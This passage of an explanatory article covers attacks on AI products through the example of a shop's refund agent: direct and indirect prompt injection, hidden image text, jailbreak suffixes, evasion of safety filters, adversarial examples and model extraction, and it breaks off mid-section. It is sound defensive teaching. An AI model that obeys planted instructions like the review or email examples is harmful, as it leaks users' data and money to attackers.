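# Prompt injection, adversarial inputs and API misuse: how AI products are attacked and how the threats are mapped before launch

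## The parts of an AI product that an attacker can reach

Attacks on AI products are deliberate attempts to make a product built on a machine-learning model work against the people who run or use it. There are three broad kinds. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model misread or misjudge it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. API misuse is abuse of the application programming interface (API) or accounts that programs use to call a model. Before launch, a team can work out from the product's design who could attack it, how, and what to do about it. Security engineers call this threat modelling, and its result is a threat map.

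An online shop that sells household goods might use an AI assistant for customer service. The assistant chats with customers on the website, reads their emails and photos of damaged goods, looks up orders, and pays refunds of up to 100 euros without staff approval. The shop's software sends text over the internet to a language model that another company hosts. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and determines who is billed.

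### One refund request

A customer writes in a shop's chat window that a lamp arrived with a cracked base, gives the order number and attaches a photo. The message and photo go first to a program called a harness, which runs on the shop's server. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes the harness as the layer that lets a model work as an agent, which means using tools to carry out a task in several steps.

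The harness passes the photo to a classifier, a small model that sorts pictures into "damaged" and "intact". It then searches the shop's files for passages relevant to the complaint: the returns policy, earlier emails from the same customer, and the product page with its buyer reviews. This step is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the software often assembles this material anew for each query and draws it from outside sources.

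Next the harness joins the pieces into one text. The system prompt comes first and gives the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, ask for a photo, and refund damaged goods within thirty days of delivery. The retrieved passages follow, then the classifier's verdict in words, then the customer's message. The harness sends this text to the hosted model, which returns a tool call, a request for software to act for the model, in this case by looking up the order. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all back. The text now includes the price (45 euros) and the delivery date, and the model returns a tool call for a refund. Code in the harness checks that the sum is within the limit and instructs the payment service. One more round produces the message that the customer sees. The harness writes all of this, including the photo and home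 address, to a log that staff consult when somebody complains.

Most agents have roughly the parts listed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026): a module that takes in observations, a language model that plans, a memory, a component that runs the tools and an interface for output. According to the survey, failures often cross from one module to another, so it helps to follow a request through the whole system.

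The hosted service splits all this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. The language model receives them as a single sequence, in which the system prompt, a stranger's review, the order record and the customer's complaint follow one another, and computes which token is likely to come next. The harness can put headings or tags between the parts, but those are tokens too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

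A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send something into it or get something out of it. For the shop, this includes the chat window, inbox, photo upload and review form, and the outgoing replies, emails and payments. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. There is one between the customer's browser and the shop's server, and programmers are used to checking what crosses it. There should be another between the customer's words and the system prompt, but the harness combines them into one text. Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text "the original sin of AI engineering" in his talk *The Lethal Trifecta*.

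### Three kinds of attack on the shop

Four questions tell the kinds of attack apart. Prompt injection takes two rows in the table, because the answers change with the attacker's position.

| Kind of attack | Who attacks? | Through which channel? | What do they gain? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Whoever supplies the data that a model has to judge | The altered photo, recording or text | A verdict of their choosing | The operator who relies on the verdict |
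| Direct prompt injection | The user | The chat window or another input field | Actions or information that the developer withheld from users | The operator, sometimes other users |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who need never use the product | Web pages, emails or files that the model reads for its user | Private data, money, or control over the answers that the user gets | Often the user |
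| API misuse | An account holder, or a thief with someone else's key | The model's programming interface | Computing at another's expense, or a copy of the model | The owner of the key, or the model's maker |

An adversarial input could come from a buyer whose lamp arrived whole but who wants to keep both the lamp and the money. The buyer photographs the lamp and uses software to change the pixels' colour values very slightly. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier returns "damaged". Vassilev and colleagues describe such an example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, while the model's prediction changes to one the attacker chose. A buyer who takes a hammer to the lamp, or sends in a stranger's photo of a broken one, commits plain fraud without an adversarial input, because the classifier judges the picture correctly.

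A customer who tries direct prompt injection adds a fake notice from the shop's management to the complaint, suspending the thirty-day rule. If the model gives the notice the same authority as the system prompt, it requests a refund for an order from last year.

In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant. Instead, the attacker leaves a review under the lamp that includes an instruction for any AI assistant to send customers to a certain web address for refunds. Days later, somebody asks about a cracked lamp, the harness retrieves the product page, and the assistant recommends a site that collects card numbers. The victim is the shop's own customer, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that many indirect attacks harm the primary user. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email example in which an unknown sender includes hidden instructions for an email agent to collect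 sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Sending private data to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration.

If a customer hides instructions in an email to the shop, the injection is direct when the assistant is answering that email, because the customer is then the user. It is indirect when the assistant reads the email while serving someone else.

API misuse may not require tricking the model. If one of the shop's programmers leaves the API key in the code that the website sends to every browser, a stranger can copy it and run other jobs on the hosted model at the shop's expense. The assistant keeps working, so the shop may not notice until the bill arrives or the provider cuts off the account. Other misuse doesn't involve the shop. A customer of the model company, with a valid account, may send many queries to reconstruct all or part of the model from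 its answers (model extraction) or to train another model on its outputs (distillation). Vassilev and colleagues count model extraction as an attack on machine learning and leave attacks on the platform around a model to traditional cybersecurity. The stolen key is mostly a traditional cybersecurity problem, although the use of a hosted model is a new thing for a thief to gain.

### Injection, jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

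A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Many people call this prompt injection, but Willison (2024) objected to that usage in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". A person who gets a bare model, with no developer's instructions in front of it, to explain how to make a poison has therefore jailbroken it without using prompt injection. The refund for last year's order was an injection but not a jailbreak, because model makers do not train their models to refuse refunds and the rule that the customer got round was the shop's own. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) describes injection as an attack on the applications that people build on top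 of language models, not on the models themselves.

Others define the terms differently. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Real Python. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from KU Leuven in Belgium, describes jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method that can serve that goal or another, such as phishing or data theft. Willison's test is probably the most practical for a business like the shop, because it points to choices the shop made. The shop decided which texts to join and which tools to attach, but it had no say in what the model's maker trained the model to refuse.

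An ordinary software flaw is in the product's code and would exist without a model. For example, an online shop has one if a customer can see a stranger's order by changing the order number in a web address. The ordinary flaw most like prompt injection is SQL injection, in which text typed into a form reaches a database as part of a command in the language SQL. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can find the place where the two were mixed and separate them. A language model has no such place, because it only ever predicts the next token.

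David C prefers to compare the assistant to a "confused deputy", a component that has privileges and can be made to use them for someone who doesn't. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, which customers cannot do themselves, and it takes text from customers. In his account, an injection can therefore do at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In the shop, that means reading order records, sending emails in the shop's name and paying out refunds within the limit. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about tools in general, saying that each one expands both the agent's "capability and its exposure".

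### Where the kinds overlap

One photo can carry two attacks. Altered pixels mislead the classifier, and if the shop also lets the language model see photos, writing in the picture can act as a prompt injection. Willison describes a picture by Riley Goodside, an early investigator of these attacks, that looked like a blank white square. It contained instructions in off-white lettering for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepted images, to say it did not know what the text said and to mention a sale at a cosmetics chain, and the model did both.

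Text can also be an adversarial input in the strict sense. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who compute a string of characters, using search methods like those behind adversarial photos, and append it to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. The string is also a jailbreak, because it is meant to make the model comply. A third party can deliver a jailbreak through prompt injection by planting it in a page that the model will read.

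API misuse overlaps with both adversarial inputs and prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has learned a model's structure and weights can prepare stronger adversarial inputs against it. A visitor who uses direct injection to get the shop's assistant to write school essays is, like the key thief, using a language model at the shop's expense, though on a smaller scale.

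An attacker can also use an injection to exploit a conventional software flaw. If the shop's website displays the assistant's replies without checking them, an attacker may be able to get program code into a reply, and the code then runs in the browser of whoever opens it.

### Harm, knowledge and success

Security engineers sort harm into three categories. Confidentiality is lost when private information gets out, such as the addresses in the shop's order records. Integrity is lost when the system produces results that serve the attacker, such as the refund for an undamaged lamp. Availability is lost when legitimate users cannot get timely service. For example, an injected sentence might tell the assistant that it is not permitted to look up orders, so customers would have to wait for a human. Vassilev and colleagues use the same categories, though they call the first one "privacy", and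 they add misuse as a fourth for generative models. Misuse, which includes most jailbreaks, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.

How hard an attack is depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers set during training. The shop can face both extremes at once. Its hosted language model is close to a black box for everyone outside the company that runs it, but if its photo classifier is a free download, a dishonest buyer can get the same file and test altered pictures on it before sending one in.

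An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. The person in the chat window has query access, which means they can send inputs to the model. The person who planted the review has what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, which means they control something the model will read later. Vassilev and colleagues also list control of the training data and of the model itself, which concern the company that trains the model more directly than a shop that rents it.

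Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which it achieves its goal. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of indirect injection with 1,054 test cases, in which attacks on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded in roughly one case in four. That rate is a share of scenarios, so it does not show how likely an attacker is to succeed by trying repeatedly in one of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, a hundred attempts give a chance of about 63 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula underestimates the chance for an attacker who learns from failures and overestimates it for one who repeats a hopeless text.

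The rate also depends on what the testers count as a success. In the shop, they could count every refund that the model requests or only those that the payment service pays. An injected request for 300 euros would succeed only by the first count, because the harness code blocks refunds above the limit.

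## Inputs crafted to make a model misread them, from 2004 to today

### Spam filters

Spammers were disguising emails to get past automatic filters years before anyone attacked an image model. Naive Bayes, a common filter at the time, scored each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in honest mail. It added up the scores in an email and blocked the email if the total passed a threshold. Spammers responded by adding words common in honest mail, which lowered the total.

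*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game in which both sides have gains and losses. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam email that got through and lost one for each word added, so adding more than twenty words always meant a net loss. The test set, from a linguistics mailing list, held 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer added the words best at getting them through. A second filter also estimated how likely each email was to be a disguised version of some other spam. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well against a spammer who swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 where the ordinary filter missed 408.

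These results assume that each side has full information about the other, which real spammers and filters lack. They also come from a single round. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Words that spammers overused stopped counting as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammers dropped them, and after a while those words began to count again.

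### Changes too small to see

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that image classifiers can fail on changes that people can't see, unlike the extra words in a spammer's email. To a classifier, a photo *x* is a list of numbers, one for each colour value. The researchers picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier give that label to *x* + *r*. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches, although each looked unchanged to a person.

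Random noise does far less harm than crafted changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still got 51 per cent right. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Pictures crafted against one digit-reading network also fooled a smaller, separately trained network 20 per cent of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled it. This carrying-over, called transfer, suggests that the flaws are not just accidents of one network's training. It later allowed attacks on models that nobody outside a company can inspect.

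### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation that relies only on a weighted sum. Suppose a model computes its score from 1,000 inputs, with weights whose average absolute size is 0.1. The attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. Each change adds an average of 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic curve, that is enough to raise the probability of "damaged" from 38 per cent to 62 per cent.

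Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03 if every weight has a size of exactly 0.1. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and even a small photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs.

A neural network isn't a plain weighted sum, but close to any given photo it may behave roughly like one. Let *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is when its weights are *θ*, the input is *x* and the correct label is *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* lists how fast the loss rises as each input rises. Write *g*ᵢ for its entries. For a small change *η*,

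*J*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*) ≈ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + Σ *η*ᵢ*g*ᵢ.

The attacker may move each input by at most *ε* and wants the sum to be as large as possible. Each term involves only one input, so the best choice is +*ε* where *g*ᵢ is positive and −*ε* where it is negative:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, of the kind that training performs millions of times. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. One network then misread 89.4 per cent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On colour photos they could change a label with an *ε* of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

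The method works, but the explanation behind it is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave between a picture and its altered version. It found more bends in the network's output in the attack direction than in random directions, whereas Goodfellow's account predicts that the network acts as a single weighted sum all along that path. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness is typical of the standard design for image classifiers.

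### Attacking a model through a stand-in

The gradient method requires the network's weights, which a company that hosts a model keeps private. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) worked around this by training a stand-in network. They sent the hosted model a small set of pictures, for example ten of each digit, and recorded only the labels it returned. They trained the stand-in on those labels, used it to generate new pictures in the directions where its output changed fastest, and had the hosted model label those too. Each round doubled the set. The stand-in did not have to be accurate overall, as long as its borders between classes were in roughly the same places as the hosted model's.

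They then crafted adversarial inputs against the stand-in and sent them to the real target. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84 per cent of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports rates of 96 per cent for a model on Amazon's service and 89 per cent for one on Google's, with only 800 queries to each. The researchers had trained all the targets through their own accounts, on simple tasks such as reading digits, so the figures show that the method works but are weaker evidence of how a large commercial classifier would fare.

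### Stickers, lenses and loudspeakers

In the physical world, an attacker can't set pixel values directly. The lighting and the camera's distance and angle change, and any of these changes could spoil a delicate pattern. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a search for patterns that survive them. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier read it as a different sign they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

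A classifier in these tests receives a picture of a sign and only has to name it, whereas a car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, which is the job of a detector. Fooling the classifier therefore doesn't show that a car would be fooled, though press accounts often assume it does. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply published the same year, with its finding in the title. The word "currently" was prudent, since nothing in principle protects detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the attack to a dotted sticker on the camera's lens, which leaves the objects in view untouched but requires the attacker to reach the camera.

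A sound recording is also a list of numbers, so gradient searches work against speech recognition too. Voice assistants had a cruder weakness, because they responded to any voice they picked up. In January 2017 a television presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and Alexa devices in viewers' homes placed orders too. The devices recognized the words correctly, so the episode was more an accidental forerunner of prompt injection than a case of misreading.

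### Training on the worst case

The obvious defence is to train the model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the model's error rate on their attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent, so the training had to include the attack itself.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

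min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change to each training picture that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average (E) of the loss on those worst cases. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within *S* could succeed.

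Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step at a smaller size and pulls the picture back inside the allowed range after each step. The search ended at similar losses from as many as 100,000 random starting points. The researchers took this as evidence that attackers who use gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss.

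Their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, shows why the strength of the attack matters. The network trained to resist attacks got 87.3 per cent of unaltered pictures right. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Ordinary training had given 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures, so the defence lowered that figure by about eight points. It also made training roughly eight times the work, because each update required seven attack steps first. Small networks trained this way ended up giving every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues still concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack theirs.

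### The broken defences of 2018

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, so attacks that follow it fail to find the adversarial inputs, even though those inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

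| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the picture at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compress, crop or rebuild the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Shift the picture towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

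(ImageNet is a large collection of ordinary photos in a thousand classes.)

The new attacks were fairly simple. Where a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues ran the real step forwards but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient backwards. Compression leaves a picture nearly unchanged, so they could treat that step as doing nothing in the backward calculation. Where a defence relied on chance, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the random resizing defence had called an attack over so many random choices "computationally impossible".

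The row-of-digits encoding, combined with adversarial training, had scored 80 per cent in its designers' tests. Its score fell to 30 per cent, lower than adversarial training alone, because the designers had trained the network against a weak attack. Mądry's method remained effective, scoring 47 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient. One is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, and another is that an attacker with no knowledge of the model beats one with full knowledge. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the picture without limit, since an attacker who can turn every photo into a plain grey square should always win. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of a sound defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a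 False Sense of Security* that some defences pass the checklist even though their apparent strength comes from bad gradients.

The more lasting lesson was that a defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, designed by someone who has studied that defence and is trying to beat it. Testers should also count a picture as safe only if it survives every attack tried. Suppose one attack works on half of the pictures and another works on the other half. Each result on its own suggests 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between the two attacks always succeeds. Researchers made the same mistakes years later when testing defences against prompt injection.

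### A guarantee, within a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defense that doesn't depend on predicting what an attacker will try next. The method makes many copies of a photo, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.

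Suppose that "intact" wins with probability *p*. If an attacker shifts the photo by *δ*, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but when *δ* is small compared with *σ* the old and new clouds largely overlap. The classifier must therefore give mostly the same answers. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case, which is a flat border between the classes at right angles to the shift. In that case, with two classes, the winning probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and ‖*δ*‖ is the length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The answer stays the same as long as this is above one half. With more classes and a runner-up of probability *q*, the guarantee holds within the radius

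*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

With *σ* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Raising *p* to 0.99 and lowering *q* to 0.01 increases it to 1.16. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each.

| Radius | ImageNet photos classified correctly with a guarantee | Correct without any attack |
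|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures hold against any attack, apart from a chance of at most 0.1 per cent per photo that random sampling made the calculation wrong. But the radii are small. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224 photo by only 4 steps out of 255 gives a change of length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

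The guarantee is also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photo, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. An answer alone, from 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. The guarantee does not rule out an attacker making the vote so close that the system declines to answer. It covers only changes measured by their length, and no radius of this kind covers a sticker or a photo taken from another angle. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to extend the guarantee to regions of other shapes and several negative results about smoothing.

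### How robust image classifiers are now

Adversarial training has improved considerably since 2017 but has not solved the problem. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed group of strong attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The network's builders reported about 74 per cent accuracy under attack in 2024, compared with 46 per cent for Mądry's network under the same limit of 8 steps out of 255. The newer network still misclassifies about one small picture in four under attack, even though the task has only ten classes.

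*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models on ImageNet, where the attacker gets only 4 steps and the models keep between 26 and 64 per cent accuracy. One of the better models gets 78.8 per cent right on unaltered photos and 62.1 per cent under attack. *VanillaBench* also reports that on CIFAR-10, robust models scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design.

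*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a classifier may beat humans on ordinary pictures and still do worse under attack than the most uninformed person would. But people also seem vulnerable to some of the same attacks when they see an image only briefly.

### From pixels to prompts

These searches are harder with text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues got around this with a program that built a jailbreak string to add to the end of a request. The program looked for tokens that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It used the gradient to find replacements that might help, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated the process. The resulting suffixes looked like gibberish. Some suffixes found on freely downloadable models also worked on closed products such as ChatGPT, much as Papernot's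 pictures had worked on the target as well as the stand-in.

Such suffixes are probably not the main danger for a product today. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that searches over text are very inefficient, sometimes little better than random, and that skilled people find stronger attacks than programs do. A person can invent a role for the model to play or gradually overcome its refusals over a long conversation. Gibberish is also easier for a filter to detect than a plausible story.

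Many products use a second model, called a safety filter, to screen the language model's requests or answers. The filter is a text classifier, so an attacker can do what spammers did and reword a message until it passes. Rando and colleagues mention that an attacker can also split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. A filter that looks at one message at a time is not guaranteed to catch this.

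Models that accept pictures let attackers refine an input in small steps, which text doesn't allow, because the gradient runs from the words of the answer to the colour values of the photo. Carlini and colleagues used this in 2023 to make openly available models produce toxic text in response to altered images. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited the software that many products use to shrink large pictures before the model sees them. This software calculates each new pixel from a few old ones by a fixed formula. An attacker who knows the formula can choose the old pixels so that writing appears only in the small version. The model then receives an instruction hidden from the user, who sees only a harmless picture. Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including the company's command-line assistant. Showing users the shrunken picture would reveal the writing.

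Some robots and experimental driving systems now use models that read text in the scene. *CHAI* (2025) placed signs with misleading instructions in view of such systems and redirected simulated drones and cars, as well as a small real vehicle. These systems read the signs correctly but wrongly obeyed them, unlike the classifier that misread a stop sign with stickers on it in 2017. The remedy has more to do with which sources a system may take instructions from, since better vision would not prevent this error.

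### Is the problem getting harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that a decade of slow progress on images should worry anyone who hopes to secure language models. The image problem was about as well defined as such problems get, because researchers agreed on what the attacker could do (change each pixel value by at most 8 steps), what counted as success (a wrong label) and how to search for attacks. It is still largely unsolved, and many published evaluations were wrong.

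Research on language models lacks all three points of agreement. An attacker may type anything, so there is no natural limit comparable to the 8 steps. A "harmful" answer has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can make mistakes or be successfully attacked itself. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Automatic searches are weak, so a defence that survives them may still fail against a capable person. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

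Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to look messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misread photos, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while a classifier has to tell cats from everything else. Rando and colleagues answer that there are too many ways to express the same knowledge. A third is that layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough. They accept that this protects users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

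The fourth view is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues largely agree about typical attacks, but see hardly any progress against the best possible one. That lack of progress matters most for products where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A shop that loses 45 euros per successful attack can tolerate some, provided that an attacker can't repeat them indefinitely.

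The case made by Rando and colleagues is also weaker for some attacks on products than for jailbreaks. They note that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an email without permission, and that a tester can check whether the email was sent. A tester can check just as easily whether a refund was issued. Finding the strongest attack is still difficult.

### The shop's photo classifier

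The most likely attacker of the shop's photo classifier is the buyer with the intact lamp, but invisible pixel changes are a poor choice for this buyer. They fool only the classifier, and staff who later open the log will see an undamaged lamp. Painting a convincing crack onto the photo with ordinary image software takes less skill and may fool both the classifier and the staff. In the terms of Dalvi and colleagues, 45 euros may not cover the cost of making the pixel changes.

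But if the classifier is a free download and somebody turns the attack into a tool, a group with many accounts could make claims in bulk at almost no cost per photo. Keeping the model's identity secret would slow the group down but wouldn't stop them, because attacks often transfer between models. The resizing and compression that the shop's upload page already performs wouldn't help much either, because Athalye and colleagues broke both when they were used as defences.

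The shop could switch to an adversarially trained classifier. If this lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by five percentage points, as *VanillaBench* suggests is possible, the classifier would misjudge about 50 more of every 1,000 honest claims. That could easily do more harm than the fraud. Randomised smoothing would give a guarantee only against small changes, and someone who can paint a crack can make larger ones.

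The stronger protections are outside the classifier. The harness can check that the order exists, that the lamp arrived within the past thirty days and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. If staff look at a random tenth of the photos, there is a 65 per cent chance that they see at least one of ten adversarial photos sent by a customer. For expensive goods, the shop can ask for the item back before it pays. To limit losses to a group with many accounts, it can cap the number of automatic refunds per day. With a cap of 20 and the existing ceiling of 100 euros each, the shop can lose at most 2,000 euros a day through automatic refunds, even if every photo fools the classifier.

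## What a model's API gives away to anyone who can query it, from 2016

A model's answer depends on its parameters, and the parameters depend on the training data, so every answer carries a little information about both. A customer with a valid account can collect that information through well-chosen queries. Papernot and colleagues trained their stand-in networks using only the labels that a hosted model returned. In 2016 most commercial services revealed much more by returning a precise probability for each possible label.

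### Solving for a model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned those probabilities into equations. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through the logistic curve. With *d* inputs the model has *d* weights *w* and a constant *β*, and it returns

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *β*)).

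Undoing the curve gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *β*.

The attacker knows both the inputs and the returned *p*, so each answer gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. With *d* + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can recover the model exactly, however much data was used to train it.

Suppose a shop scores refund claims for fraud from two inputs, the order's value *x*₁ in hundreds of euros and the customer's number of earlier refunds *x*₂. An attacker sends three queries:

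| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | *β* = −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | *w*₁ + *β* = −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | *w*₂ + *β* = −1.0 |

So *w*₁ is 0.5 and *w*₂ is 1. The attacker can now score any claim without paying for another query. If the shop rejects claims that score 50 per cent or more, it will not reject a claim from a customer with one earlier refund on any order below 200 euros.

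Across several data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a two-class model of this kind. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognizes digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for 7 cents. On BigML, another service, they copied a decision tree for credit risk with 1,150 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attack on the decision tree works differently because a tree has no smooth curve to undo. The attacker changes one feature of the input at a time and notes where the confidence value changes, which helps identify the branch that the input reached.

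The researchers attacked small models that they had trained in their own accounts. Even a neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly. Nobody could make an exact copy of a large language model this way, so attackers use distillation instead.

The obvious control is to round the probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect in these tests. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. In the shop's case, an attacker can still calculate weights of 0.48 and 1.00 from the rounded answers 0.12, 0.18 and 0.27. Withholding probabilities altogether raised the average number of queries needed to attack a two-class model from 41 to about 2,050, because the attacker then has to search for the points where the label changes. But it also makes the classifier less useful to honest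 customers. A shop that sends doubtful photos to its staff needs to know whether the classifier's confidence is 51 or 99 per cent.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden width. Its last layer, a matrix *W*, turns this list into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

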